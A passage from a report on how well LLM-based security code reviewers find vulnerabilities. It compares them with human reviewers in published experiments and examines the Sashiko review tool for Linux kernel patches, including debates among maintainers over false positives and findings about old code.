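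All ten agents assigned to the claimed flaw confirmed it. Agarwal writes that more than 80 agents endorsed it, but according to the detailed account, that was the number of agents in the whole campaign. Copies of one model aren't independent, and even different models tend to share mistakes. Agarwal cites research in which pairs of language models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Critics from another model family can help, though in this campaign they removed only about five candidates that had survived the earlier steps.

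Critics can also reject real flaws. In lcms2, a library for converting colours, the agents unanimously rejected an integer overflow because the smallest file known to trigger it was 174 megabytes, and they found no plausible way for an attacker to deliver a file that large. A human overruled them, and another agent then found a 4.8-kilobyte file that triggered it. The flaw became CVE-2026-41254. Agarwal didn't measure recall, so nobody knows how many other real flaws the critics discarded.

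### Running a proof of concept

The OpenSSL test showed that the other agents had reasoned their way to the wrong answer. But accepting only findings with a proof of concept would mean rejecting real flaws when nobody manages to build one.

Zhang and Chen's results give a rough limit on the share of real flaws that execution fails to demonstrate. Their agents confirmed 20,510 flaws by execution and left 7,981 labels undecided. If every undecided label were correct, execution would have failed to demonstrate 28% of the flaws in those two groups. The true share is probably lower, because many labels in these datasets are wrong. But the agents knew which function to attack and could read the later repair. A reviewer of a new change has neither advantage and would probably fail more often.

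*From Verdict to Diagnosis* confirmed 14 of PRGuard's discoveries by reading the source, but left two of them out of the benchmark because it couldn't complete a proof of concept for them.

A flaw that doesn't cause a crash needs a test designed for it. To demonstrate a missing ownership check, for instance, the tester has to set up two accounts and show that one can change the other's order. The test can also be wrong. In Agarwal's search of wolfSSL, another cryptographic library, a proof of concept meant to detect a leak instead detected its own calculation. Running the proof of concept on the code from before the change would help catch such mistakes. If it gives the same result there, either the test is faulty or the flaw predates the change.

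Running the code is also risky when a stranger wrote the change. PRGuard never runs code from the repository. A reviewer that does needs an isolated machine and has to build the program first, while the developer waits to merge.

### Different answers to the same question

A language model can review the same change twice and reach different conclusions. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* reports a second run of PRGuard on the 44 changes with a missing or removed check. With GPT-5.5, the verdict changed between blocking and not blocking in 8 cases, but whether PRGuard identified the flaw changed in only 2. With DeepSeek, the numbers were 11 and 3. The diagnosis was more stable than the decision to block with both models. A developer could sometimes get a blocked change through by running the review again.

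At a workshop of the 2026 ARES security conference, Neef and colleagues presented a study of how consistently six models find vulnerabilities in existing code. They tested each model three times on all 20 combinations of five prompts and four WordPress plugins, each plugin with a known vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall detection rate, at 63%, but its rate was 55% in the first round, 70% in the second and 65% in the third. The share of combinations with the same outcome in all three rounds ranged from 50% for two Qwen models to 95% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

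A model can be consistent but inaccurate if it misses the same flaw every time. Gemini found only 48% of the flaws. All six models missed the flaw in a plugin called Responsive Lightbox in all 90 runs, so more runs of the same models would probably not have helped. The plugin makes a visitor's text safe to display, but then processes it again in a way that can make it dangerous. Models that examined this line concluded that the first step had made the text safe. The flaw also requires a setting that is off by default.

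Repeated runs matter more for flaws that a model finds occasionally. In 2025, Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code that included the known kernel flaw, without a harness to let it explore the code. He told it which kind of flaw to look for and asked it to report nothing rather than a false positive. In 100 runs, the model found the flaw 8 times, reported no flaw 66 times and gave 28 false reports. These figures add up to 102, so at least one must be slightly off. With about 12,000 lines, it found the flaw only once in 100 runs, but the reports from those larger runs also included the new vulnerability. Heelan estimated about one useful result for every 50 useless ones.

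The o3 figures no longer reflect what models can do, but they show how repeated runs affect both missed flaws and false reports. If each run has an independent 8% chance of finding the flaw, ten runs have a 57% chance of finding it at least once. At the rate Heelan observed, they would also produce about three false reports. Results also varied in Semgrep's tests, where three identical runs on one application produced 3, 6 and 11 findings.

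A team might try to filter out noise by accepting only findings that appear in at least two of three runs. For a flaw that the model finds in 8% of runs, this rule would lower the detection rate to about 2%. The rule works much better for flaws that the model usually finds, but it doesn't filter out a mistake that the model makes every time, such as the padding oracle.

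## Human reviewers compared with LLM reviewers

Human reviewers also miss vulnerabilities, raise false alarms and disagree about the same code. The value of an LLM reviewer that finds 60% of vulnerabilities therefore depends partly on how many a person would find. Researchers have measured human detection rates much as they test models, by asking developers to review code with known flaws.

### Experiments with known flaws

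In an experiment published in 2013, thirty paid developers manually reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the better results may have come from reporting every suspicion. The developers were searching a whole application, which is closer to what an LLM bug finder does than to code review.

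*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that was more like an ordinary review. The researchers showed 146 people a Java change of about 140 lines that managed employees' vacations. Of these people, 105 reported at least three years of professional programming. The researchers said they wanted to improve code review and didn't mention security.

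Each participant got one of two versions of the change. In one, the program built a database query by pasting in text from the user:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM tblemployees WHERE employeeID='" + employeeID + "'"
```

If a user enters `' OR '1'='1` as the employee ID, the condition becomes true for every employee. This is SQL injection, one of the best-known vulnerabilities. In the other version, the program accepts a negative amount, which benefits the user. Both flaws occur because the program doesn't check its input.

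After the first review, the researchers told the participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying which, and let them look again.

| Flaw | Reviewers | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Negative amount | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |

Reviewers found SQL injection about three times as often as the negative-amount vulnerability. (Braz and colleagues write "seven times more likely", but that is an odds ratio.) Many who found the SQL injection said it was common and easy to notice. The negative-amount vulnerability is no harder to understand, but it doesn't look like a textbook example, so a reviewer has to think of the attack.

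The warning helped 20 of the 80 people who had missed their flaw to find it. Some of them said they had been checking for good programming practice and hadn't thought about security. The other 60 still missed it, so inattention was only part of the problem.

Human reviewers can also mistake an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. The researchers had planted an ordinary bug in both versions to check that participants were making an effort, and about half found it. Eight said they missed the negative amount because they thought this bug was the vulnerability. CodeRabbit made a similar mistake when it blocked a change for the wrong reason.

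### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of the instructions directly in a follow-up experiment, reported in *Less is More*. They gave 150 participants a 160-line Java change that registered users of a web service and contained two flaws. If a database query failed, the program wrote the whole query to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

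| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the change | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist made for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Only one of the 33 participants who received no security instructions noticed the logged password. That person worked at a bank that warned its staff about exactly this mistake. Another participant in that group, who missed the MD5 flaw, had assumed somebody else would assess the security separately.

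Across both flaws, the detection rate rose from 12% without security instructions to 54% with them. The checklists produced no statistically significant further improvement, even though the short one contained only items relevant to the change. Some participants read the checklist only after their review or ignored it. Others considered the item on password protection but didn't know that MD5 was weak.

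Developers may not realise how rarely they think about security. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) found that most developers don't immediately mention security as something they focus on in a review but, when asked about it, say they always consider it.

Before buying an LLM reviewer, a team could try asking its own reviewers to look for security problems, which the experiment suggests is a cheap way to improve reviews. It is unclear how long the effect would last, because the participants read the instruction only once, just before a single review. A developer who sees the same reminder on every change may stop noticing it, whereas a model gets its prompt afresh each time.

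A model sold as a security reviewer is told to look for vulnerabilities, so the fairest comparison is with human reviewers who were told the same. Comparing it with the 3% and 21% for reviewers without that instruction would credit the model with an advantage that comes from the instruction.

A second reviewer would also help. If two people picked at random from the 41 who had only the security instruction review the change separately, the chance that at least one finds the MD5 flaw is 1 − 0.39², or about 85%, compared with 61% for one person. For the logged password, the chance rises from 46% to about 71%. Reviewers who work together probably add less because they often have similar training and habits. Adding reviewers also takes more time, and Braz and colleagues cite the 2013 experiment for the view that manual review can be impractical when finding a vulnerability takes several people.

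Neither online experiment reports how many false vulnerabilities participants flagged. The security instruction may well have raised that number too, as a more demanding prompt does with models. The false positive rate of people reviewing changes for security is therefore unknown, so nobody can say whether an LLM reviewer raises more false alarms than a colleague would.

The detection rates may not apply to real projects either. The participants were volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code in return for a five-dollar donation to charity, and people who have to maintain the code may be more careful. But the changes were short and self-contained, which makes a review easier. The rate also varied by flaw, from 3% for the logged password to 65% for SQL injection among reviewers who hadn't heard anything about security, so there is no single human detection rate to compare a model with.

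### Why flaws escaped review in Chromium OS

Real reviews involve larger changes and reviewers who know the project. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) examines such reviews in Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's Chromebook operating system. It compares 516 reviews in which someone caught a security flaw with 374 in which reviewers approved a change that introduced one.

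The study found successful reviews by searching the comments on about 405,000 changes for 105 words such as "overflow" and "race", then reading the results. It counted a catch only if the author of the change accepted it, for instance by replying "Good catch" or making the recommended edit. It found unsuccessful reviews by taking 239 security bugs that the project later fixed and tracing them to the changes that introduced them.

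The 516 catches make up 58% of the total of 890, but that figure doesn't measure how often reviewers catch flaws, because the two groups come from different searches. The search for caught flaws leaves out any that a reviewer described without using one of the 105 words, and the search for missed flaws leaves out those that nobody has found yet. One bug can also lead back to several changes. The design comes from medicine, where researchers compare patients who have a disease with similar people who don't. It can show what distinguishes the two groups, but not how common the disease is.

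Reviewers were better at catching flaws they could recognise from a few lines of code, such as a call to an unsafe function, a miscalculated buffer size or a resource the program never releases. They more often missed flaws in input validation and authentication, and flaws that depend on how long a resource stays in use. The last kind includes the curl flaw that all eight models in SecPRBench misdiagnosed.

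Paul and colleagues also built a statistical model to distinguish reviews that caught a flaw from reviews that missed one. Given one review of each kind, the model correctly identified which was which 91% of the time. Reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw when the change touched many directories or when the file had already been changed many times. They were more likely to catch one when the change was a bug fix, or when the author and the reviewer had often reviewed each other's work.

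Human and LLM reviewers thus seem to share at least one weakness. In SecPRBench, too, recall was much lower for flaws that took several files to explain. This makes an LLM reviewer less useful as a second check on large changes, where human reviewers need the most help.

Two of the other results are harder to interpret. Reviews that took longer caught more flaws, perhaps because the extra time helped reviewers find them. But finding a flaw also makes a review longer, since the code's author has to fix it. Developers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a flaw, perhaps because they receive the most difficult changes or have too many to read. The study can't separate these explanations from a real decline in care, so it isn't a reason to prefer inexperienced reviewers.

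Reviewers also seldom raise security in ordinary reviews of the Chromium browser, a related project. Only about 1% of their comments concern possible security flaws, according to a study that Braz and colleagues cite.

### A test on flaws that people missed

The changes in SecPRBench had all been merged, and the Airbnb test used vulnerabilities from the company's own records. A model's score on either test therefore measures how well it catches flaws that got past whatever human review the changes received.

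Suppose developers submit changes with 100 flaws. Human reviewers catch 60, and the other 40 are merged. Years later, researchers collect those 40 flaws and give a model the changes that introduced them. The model finds 30.

| | Caught by reviewers | Missed and merged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Found by the model | unknown | 30 | 30 to 90 |

The model has a recall of 75% on the flaws that people missed. Human reviewers score 0% on the same collection, but only because it leaves out everything they caught. Nobody has tested the model on the other 60 flaws, so its recall on all 100 could be anything from 30% to 90%. If it finds a share x of those 60, its overall recall is

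(60x + 30) / 100

which is higher than the reviewers' 60% only if x is more than one half.

Two different models can have the same score of 75%. For example, Model A might find 50 of the 60 flaws that human reviewers catch and Model B only 15, while each finds 30 flaws that the reviewers miss. Either model, used alongside the reviewers, would raise the total from 60 to 90. But if a team replaced its reviewers with the model, the total would rise to 80 with Model A and fall to 45 with Model B.

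The 75% therefore measures what the model adds to human review, which is what a team needs to know if it plans to keep its reviewers. It doesn't show whether the model is better than human reviewers. The same would be true of a test on old Linux kernel patches that people merged and later had to fix.

The test by Yu and colleagues contained only defects that human reviewers had caught. This biases the comparison in favor of the human reviewers, who would score 100%, so a model could at best equal them.

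A model probably does better on the flaws that human reviewers catch than on those they miss, because the caught flaws are likely to be easier on average. The flaws that reviewers caught in Chromium OS often needed only a few lines of context to spot, and models also do best when one file is enough. But reviewers may catch some flaws because they talked with the author or remember an earlier incident, and a model that has only the repository can't use that knowledge.

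Even the figure for what the model adds may be too high, because researchers can test the model only on missed flaws that somebody has since found. If 20 of the 40 are still undiscovered, the 75% applies only to the other 20, and the undiscovered ones may be harder to catch. The total of 90 also assumes that people still catch 60 flaws when they have the model, but they may catch fewer if they start to rely on it.

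### People and models on the same code

A fair comparison would give human and LLM reviewers the same code changes, some vulnerable and some secure, along with the repository and the same instructions. It would score their diagnoses as well as their false alarms. None of the studies discussed here does this adequately.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Security-Focused Code Reviews* (McQuade, 2025) compares models with human review and automatic scanners on well-known vulnerabilities in open-source projects such as Django and Log4j. But the models received the vulnerable code in isolation, with increasingly specific prompts about what to look for. A reviewer of a real change has to find the relevant code first. Vulnerabilities this well known are also very likely to appear in a model's training data.

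Dozono, Gasiba and Stocco (2026), in *Large Language Models for Secure Code Assessment*, tested both models and people, though mostly on different code. The models, all available by mid-2024, had to label 378 snippets, half of them vulnerable, in five programming languages. With the best prompt, GPT-4o had a recall of 97% and a precision of 72%, while GPT-4 Turbo had a recall of 82% and a precision of 81%. These figures imply that GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 38% of the snippets that weren't vulnerable, and GPT-4 Turbo about 19%.

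The prompt made a big difference here too. When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was an experienced developer with a good knowledge of security, its recall reached 100%, but its precision fell to 57%. It flagged about three quarters of the secure snippets as vulnerable, so the perfect recall was of little use.

### Developers with a model's help

Dozono and colleagues then built the models into CodeGuardian, a code editor extension that checks whether highlighted code is vulnerable and names the type of flaw. They tested it with 22 professional developers, split into two groups of 11 with similar experience. Each developer reviewed six snippets, five of which had a vulnerability, and had up to five minutes per snippet to name any vulnerability. One group used CodeGuardian, while the other could search the internet but not use any language model.

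The median developer with CodeGuardian got all six right and needed about 10 minutes in total. The median developer without it got two right, and that group typically took about 25 minutes. Despite the small groups, differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the results depend on the choice of snippets. When GPT-4o had to name the type of flaw in the larger test, its best recall was 74%. If its mistakes were independent, it would name all five flaws correctly about 22% of the time at that rate. Either these five snippets were easier for the model than most, or the developers corrected some of its answers. The paper doesn't report CodeGuardian's answers without the developers' input.

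The task also suited the tool unusually well. CodeGuardian displays the name of a flaw, which is what the developers had to give, so they could do well by copying its answer. A real reviewer would have to decide whether to believe it. Only one snippet had no flaw, so the experiment provides little evidence of what developers do when the tool raises a false alarm. The group without the tool also used nearly all of its 30 minutes and might have done better with more time.

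CodeGuardian can't analyse several files together, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would help when a flaw depends on code in other files. The experiment does suggest that a model can supply knowledge that a developer lacks. In the 2022 experiment, many of the participants who missed the MD5 flaw didn't know that MD5 was weak, and they didn't learn it from a checklist. A model's finding can include the line number and an explanation of the flaw.

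The same findings could draw attention away from the rest of the change. The CodeGuardian experiment couldn't detect this effect, because each snippet was short and had at most one flaw to name. Tufano and others (2024) ran controlled experiments in which developers used automatically generated reviews to help them review code with planted problems, not all of them security flaws. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) cites this work when noting that highlighted lines can cause reviewers to miss other important areas.

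Model B and the human reviewers, working separately, would find 90 of the 100 flaws. If the reviewers checked only the places that Model B had marked, they would find at most 45, fewer than the 60 they would have found without it. With Model A, they would find up to 80, but they would miss 10 flaws that they would otherwise have caught. A team can't tell from a model's recall on human misses which of these two cases it is in.

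The observation influenced the design of an experiment that Aðalsteinsson and colleagues ran at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. Ten employees each reviewed two of the company's pull requests with an LLM assistant. For one, the assistant began with a summary of the change and a list of possible concerns. For the other, it produced no output until the reviewer asked a question, so that reviewers would read all the code in their usual way.

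Most reviewers preferred to get the model's summary first, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. They valued understanding the change faster but worried about false positives and how far to trust the summary. The researchers asked about experiences and didn't measure how many flaws the reviewers found. Getting the summary first carries the greater risk of narrowing a reviewer's attention, and reviewers preferred it most in the situations where they are least able to notice what the model has left out.

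A team could reduce that risk by showing the model's findings only after the human reviewer has finished. Reviewers would then save less time, since they would have to understand the change without the summary. A team could fairly easily test whether this catches more flaws by using planted flaws like those Braz and colleagues used.

The evidence on time is thin as well. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, a pilot for a larger study, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) asked eight PhD students to find and repair vulnerabilities in short Python programs. The students knew that each program had a flaw, but not what it was or where. They took 13.8 minutes on average with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, and 15.6 minutes without it. This reduction of about 11% is far smaller than the 60% in the CodeGuardian experiment. Much of the difference may be because repairing a flaw takes more work than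 naming one. The students also had a 20-minute limit.

In a pilot by Biolo and colleagues, eight of 16 repairs made with the model passed the security tests, compared with seven of 16 made without it. Two repairs made without the model passed the ordinary tests but failed the security tests, and none made with it did. The researchers had expected the model to produce more of these repairs, which look right but leave the flaw in place. A difference of one or two repairs means very little, and the full study is meant to have 60 professional developers.

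Together, the experiments make it likely that a good model helps developers recognise flaws in code they are already looking at. It is still unclear how much it helps them review a whole change, or how many flaws they miss because they trust it.

### Published rates for people and models

The human and LLM rates also differ in what they count. Braz and colleagues measured how many of 80 people found one particular SQL injection, while SecPRBench measures how many of 265 flaws one model found. The first figure depends heavily on the flaw and the second on the model. To put them on the same scale, researchers would need many people to review many flaws. Until then, a higher percentage in one row of this table than in another doesn't mean that one reviewer is better:

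| Reviewer | Task | Unit | Detection | False alarms | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 paid developers, 2013 | Search a small web application | Developer, seven flaws | None found all seven | Rose with the number of real reports | Closer to LLM bug finders than to reviewers |
| Developers in Braz and colleagues, 2021 | Review a short change, security not mentioned | Developer, one flaw | 65% (SQL injection), 21% (negative amount) | Not reported | Poor, because models usually have security instructions |
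| Developers in Braz and colleagues, 2022 | Review a short change, security not mentioned | Developer, per flaw | 3% (logged password), 21% (MD5) | Not reported | Poor, for the same reason |
| Developers in Braz and colleagues, 2022 | The same change, asked to look for security problems | Developer, per flaw | 46% (logged password), 61% (MD5) | Not reported | Similar instructions to an LLM reviewer, but only two planted flaws |
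| Developers in Dozono and colleagues, no model | Name the flaw in six snippets | Answer | Median of 33% correct | Not separated | Directly comparable with the next row |
| Developers in Dozono and colleagues, with CodeGuardian | The same six snippets | Answer | Median of 100% correct | Not separated | Measures a person and a model together |
| GPT-4 Turbo in Dozono and colleagues | Label 378 snippets | Snippet | 82% | 19% of sound snippets | Easier than naming the flaw, as the developers had to |
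| Eight models on SecPRBench | Review real changes | Flaw | 32.5% to 78.1% | Not measured | Only flaws that had already been merged |
| GPT-5.5 at Airbnb | Review real pull requests | Flaw | 57% | Not measured | Only flaws from company records, 40 cases |
| PRGuard with GPT-5.5 | Block vulnerable changes | Change | 68% | 10% of repaired controls | Counts blocks for any reason, and most changes derive from published fixes |

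## LLM review of Linux kernel patches

Developers of Linux, the operating-system kernel inside most servers and Android phones, still review code by email. An author sends a patch, or a series of related patches, to a mailing list, and other developers reply with comments. The maintainer of the affected subsystem (a part of the kernel, such as networking or memory management) then decides whether to accept it. Because the lists are public, an LLM reviewer can read every patch, and outsiders can read its comments.

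On 17 March 2026, Google engineer Roman Gushchin announced Sashiko in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026). Sashiko uses an LLM to review all patches sent to the main Linux kernel mailing list and several others. It used Gemini 3.1 Pro at the time, and Google paid for the computing. The code is open source and belongs to the Linux Foundation.

The prompts began with Chris Mason, a kernel developer at Meta. According to Linux Stans' *Linux 7.4-rc2*, he had already been running LLM reviews on patches to networking and to BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users. Some of the prompts apply to the whole kernel and others to one subsystem. Gushchin thinks a short list of things that are hard to grasp from the code helps the model find more bugs and raise fewer false alarms, while long documentation might make its reviews worse.

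### Eleven stages

Sashiko doesn't ask the model for a review in one go. The README of the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5* lists eleven stages, and in the first seven the model looks for a different kind of problem each time:

| Stage | What the model examines | Mistakes it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal of the change | Design flaws, and changes that would break programs relying on the kernel's existing interface |
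| 2 | Whether the code does what its description claims | Missing pieces, undocumented side effects, misuse of other functions |
| 3 | The order in which the code runs | Logic errors, unchecked results, unhandled errors, counts that are off by one |
| 4 | Memory and other resources | Memory that the kernel never releases, releases twice, or uses after releasing |
| 5 | Operations that run in parallel | Deadlocks, in which operations wait for each other forever, and unsafe access to shared data |
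| 6 | Security | Access outside a buffer, data that can change between a check and its use, leaks of uninitialised memory |
| 7 | Drivers and other hardware code | Wrong access to device registers, and mistakes in sharing memory with a device |

Only stage 6 has "security" in its name, but several other stages also cover vulnerabilities. The curl flaw that all eight models in SecPRBench misdiagnosed was a use-after-free, which belongs to stage 4. The Firefox flaw involving two threads belongs to stage 5.

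The remaining four stages reduce the results to one email. Stage 8 merges duplicates. Stage 9 compares the surviving concerns with those the model dismissed, and keeps only those that the code supports. For example, if the model flags a possible memory leak in one stage but dismisses it in another because the caller releases the memory, stage 9 checks which conclusion is right. Stage 10 checks the remaining concerns again, removes false positives and estimates severity. In stage 11, the model writes a polite reply in the style of the kernel mailing lists, with comments beside the relevant lines.

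Like PRGuard, Sashiko looks for possible flaws and confirms them in separate steps. But its README describes no stage that builds or runs the patched kernel, so Sashiko supports its findings only with written arguments. The README also warns that Sashiko can find a bug in one run and miss it in the next, given the same patch.

### The replay test

When kernel developers fix a bug, they usually add a "Fixes:" line to the description, naming the change that introduced it. Gushchin used these lines to collect 1,000 recent bugs and tested how many Sashiko could find in the changes that introduced them. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 53%, or 53.6% according to the README. A couple of months earlier, it had found a percentage in the low 30s. Gushchin attributes the increase to better models, a better review protocol and better subsystem prompts, but does not separate their effects.

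With a sample of 1,000, chance would move the result by only about three points either way. The test's method is a bigger source of uncertainty. Gushchin measured a system he had helped to build, and he didn't explain in his announcement how closely a finding had to match the bug to count. The matching rule can change the result a lot, because a finding in the right file often describes a different problem, as it did in SecPRBench.

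Sashiko can also give the model related commits from the project's history, whereas SecPRBench hides the history. If Sashiko's test didn't hide later commits, the model could in principle have seen the fix. If the team used the same 1,000 bugs to improve its prompts, the prompts may work better on those bugs than on new ones. Sashiko includes a tool for testing it on known bugs, so other people could check the result.

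The test also doesn't measure how well Sashiko finds vulnerabilities, because Gushchin didn't report a separate rate for them. He deliberately left the collection unfiltered, so it includes build failures, performance problems and other bugs with no security consequence. If 200 of the 1,000 bugs were vulnerabilities, Sashiko could have found nearly all of them or hardly any and still scored 53%. Its rate for vulnerabilities may well be higher than 53%, since models did best on memory flaws in SecPRBench, and the kernel is mostly written in C, where such flaws are common. Gushchin considers many of the 1,000 bugs very hard or impossible to spot by reading the code, and doubts that any reviewer could reach 100%.

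All 1,000 bugs had passed human review, so the 53% figure is an estimate of what Sashiko could add to the existing reviewers. The figure doesn't support the README's remark that the tool is "in some sense" already above the human level.

### How much of a review is noise

Gushchin found false positives much harder to measure. After checking reviews by hand, he concluded that Sashiko was rarely "dead wrong" but sometimes nitpicked or raised too many unimportant points. The README gives a false positive rate "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and adds that most of these false positives are a grey zone. It doesn't define the rate, but if the rate is the share of findings that are wrong, precision would be above 80%.

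Gushchin asked for a better benchmark, ideally one that included commits experts had certified as perfect. Lorenzo Stoakes, who helps maintain the kernel's memory management, doubted that the kernel had any perfect commits and said his own certainly weren't. Gushchin agreed that this was why the problem was so hard.

Stoakes had tried Sashiko on his own patches. The day after the announcement, Stoakes (2026) replied that it got quite a bit wrong and produced a lot more noise than Mason's prompts did with Claude. He still found it useful, but didn't want it to email reviews to the memory-management list yet. Later that day, he pointed to one of his patch series, where he had fixed several bugs because of the reviews, and guessed that the findings had been "maybe 50/50 noise/signal".

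That was one person's impression of one patch series, but Stoakes knew the code and had to act on each comment, so his guess is more informative than an outsider's quick check. It may also contradict Gushchin's figure less than it seems to, because a busy maintainer would treat a correct but trivial comment as noise, while someone checking whether the model was wrong would count it as right. The precision of Anthropic's scan of curl depended on a similar choice about what to count.

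The difference between the two tools may come partly from Mason's prompts. In his reply to Stoakes, Gushchin said he thought they had initially leaned heavily towards avoiding false positives, even if that meant missing real problems, though he had no firm data on this. Mason was apparently considering relaxing the prompts. The tools also used different models and protocols, which may account for some of the difference.

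Andrew Morton, who also maintains the memory-management code, cited a higher figure, a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs. Stoakes objected that this was the rate per review, so the share of correct comments could be much lower.

The size of the gap depends on how many findings a review contains. In a sample of 204 Sashiko reviews from the memory-management list, there were 466 findings, or 2.3 per review. If 60% of those reviews had at least one correct finding, that makes about 122 reviews. With only one correct finding in each, the precision per finding would be 122 out of 466, or 26%. If every finding in the same 122 reviews were correct, and those reviews were of average length, it would be 60%. Independent findings would give a figure of roughly a third:

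1 − (1 − p)^2.3 = 0.6, so p ≈ 0.33

Morton's figure comes from a different set of reviews, so these numbers only illustrate the size of the gap. Findings in one review probably aren't independent, because one misreading of a patch may lead to several wrong comments.

To reduce the noise, Gushchin suggested that Sashiko email only reviews reporting critical or high-severity bugs, such as memory corruption, or that it always email the author and copy the maintainers only when there were serious concerns. Both ideas rely on the model's estimate of severity. In Anthropic's open-source campaign, the model's severity estimates were much less accurate than its judgments of whether a flaw was real.

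Feedback from developers might help more. Mason improved his BPF prompts by reading the replies to the model's comments one by one. Stoakes was willing to mark which parts of a review were useful if it took little effort. Such marks would also measure precision in ordinary use, which no benchmark does.

### True findings about old code

Sashiko instructs the model to read the code around a change. Without that context, a reviewer would miss flaws like the one in Wasmtime, where the changed code no longer matched a caller elsewhere. But by reading the surrounding code, the model can also find bugs that predate the change.

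Brian Exelbierd, who works on Linux at Microsoft, wondered whether such findings explained some of the maintainers' frustration. For *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), he downloaded Sashiko's reviews of all 406 patch sets on the memory-management list as of 1 April. Of these, 252 had findings, and the full text was available for 204. He sorted the 466 findings with a program that looked for about 50 word patterns. For example, the program counted "This patch adds" as evidence that a finding concerned the change itself, and "not introduced by this patch" as evidence that it concerned older code.

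| Subject of the finding | Share of findings | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| The submitted patch | 72% | 74 words |
| How the patch interacts with existing code | 12% | 103 words |
| A problem that was there before | 9% | 62 words |
| Not classified | 8% | 47 words |

Findings about older problems appeared in 19% of reviews. In those reviews, they made up an average of 28% of the text and added about 19 lines, though in a few they made up more than three quarters of the text. If these figures cover the same 204 reviews, there were about 42 such findings in 39 reviews, so an affected author usually received only one.

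Exelbierd also tested whether developers who changed code near an existing bug kept getting reports of it. He compared the wording of reviews within 16 other subsystems and found only one very similar pair, for two similar patches by the same author. This makes frequent repetition unlikely, but the comparison could miss the same bug described in different words. Some subsystems also had only a handful of patches, so a bug had little chance of coming up twice.

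The 9% is probably too low. In *does this undercount "complains about existing problem" ?* (2026), the reader pm215 pointed out that the program counts a problem as old only if Sashiko's review describes it as old. He cited a light-sensor driver review that was entirely about existing problems but didn't say so. About half of it concerned lines that appeared in the diff only as context. Exelbierd confirmed that his method wouldn't count this review. He had decided against classifying the findings with a language model because it would have needed extensive training and checking first.

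An unlabelled finding about old code could easily be counted in the largest category, problems in the patch, because "missing check" was one of the phrases used to identify them. If a tenth of the findings in that category were about older code, the share of findings about older code would rise from 9% to about 16%. Exelbierd didn't assess whether any of the findings were correct, so his figures can't settle the disagreement between Morton and Stoakes.

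Even a correct finding about old code makes work for the developer who submitted the patch. Suppose a developer changes two lines of a driver, and the review reports that a function just above them uses memory after releasing it. Somebody else wrote that function, perhaps 15 years ago, so the developer has to learn how it works to check the report. A fix normally needs its own patch, with its own explanation and test, and the developer may not have the hardware to test it. Sashiko then reviews the new patch and the code around it, and may find another old bug.

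The developer could ignore the finding, but the review is public and, as Corbet (2026) noted in *Development tools*, some maintainers expect authors to respond. As Exelbierd puts it, the author is "now the person who has been told about it." Publishing a finding about an exploitable old flaw also gives attackers information before a fix exists, a risk that doesn't apply to flaws in unmerged patches.

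These findings shouldn't be discarded, because old flaws are already on users' machines. They should go to the people responsible for the old code, without delaying a patch that didn't cause the flaws. Gushchin's idea of writing to the patch's author in every case would send findings about less serious bugs to that author instead. pm215 suggested a web page where people could mark each finding as correct, false or pre-existing, as they can with Coverity, a static analyser. Those marks would also provide a better estimate than Exelbierd's patterns.

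Some old code may not be worth repairing. Kernel developers have started removing little-used drivers in which LLM bug finders and fuzzers keep finding flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026). In April, the developer Andrew Lunn proposed deleting nearly 28,000 lines of networking code for hardware from the era of ISA and PCMCIA cards. Deleting a driver removes its vulnerabilities, but it also leaves anyone still using the hardware without a driver in new kernels.

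### More patches and more models

Reviewers had far more patches to read by late summer. Developers had fixed roughly 500 catalogued vulnerabilities per release through much of the Linux 6 series, but they fixed more than 1,500 in Linux 7.2. Tom's Hardware attributes the rise mainly to people searching the code with AI tools, and somebody has to review each fix. "We are completely overwhelmed," wrote Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, who estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 patches his team had handled for Linux 7.3 were unimportant fixes, clean-ups or clarifications driven by AI.

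The networking maintainers responded with more LLM review. According to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026), Kicinski reported in August that they had secured a budget for it and were running several frontier models on each patch to filter out invented problems. Comparing the models' findings works less well for mistakes that the models share, and it could also discard real flaws that only one model finds. Neither Posch nor Tom's Hardware reports how many false findings the comparison removes or how many bugs it catches.

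LLM reviewers can also disagree with each other. In November, Phillip Lougher, who created the SquashFS file system and maintains it in the kernel, wrote that he was close to giving up the job. According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Мэйнтейнер SquashFS оказался на грани ухода из-за AI-рецензирования патчей* (2026), Lougher had prepared 23 patches after a growing number of AI-generated bug reports. Only four fixed problems that AI had found, and he had found the rest himself. Morton then sent him a review of the series by Anthropic's Claude Fable.

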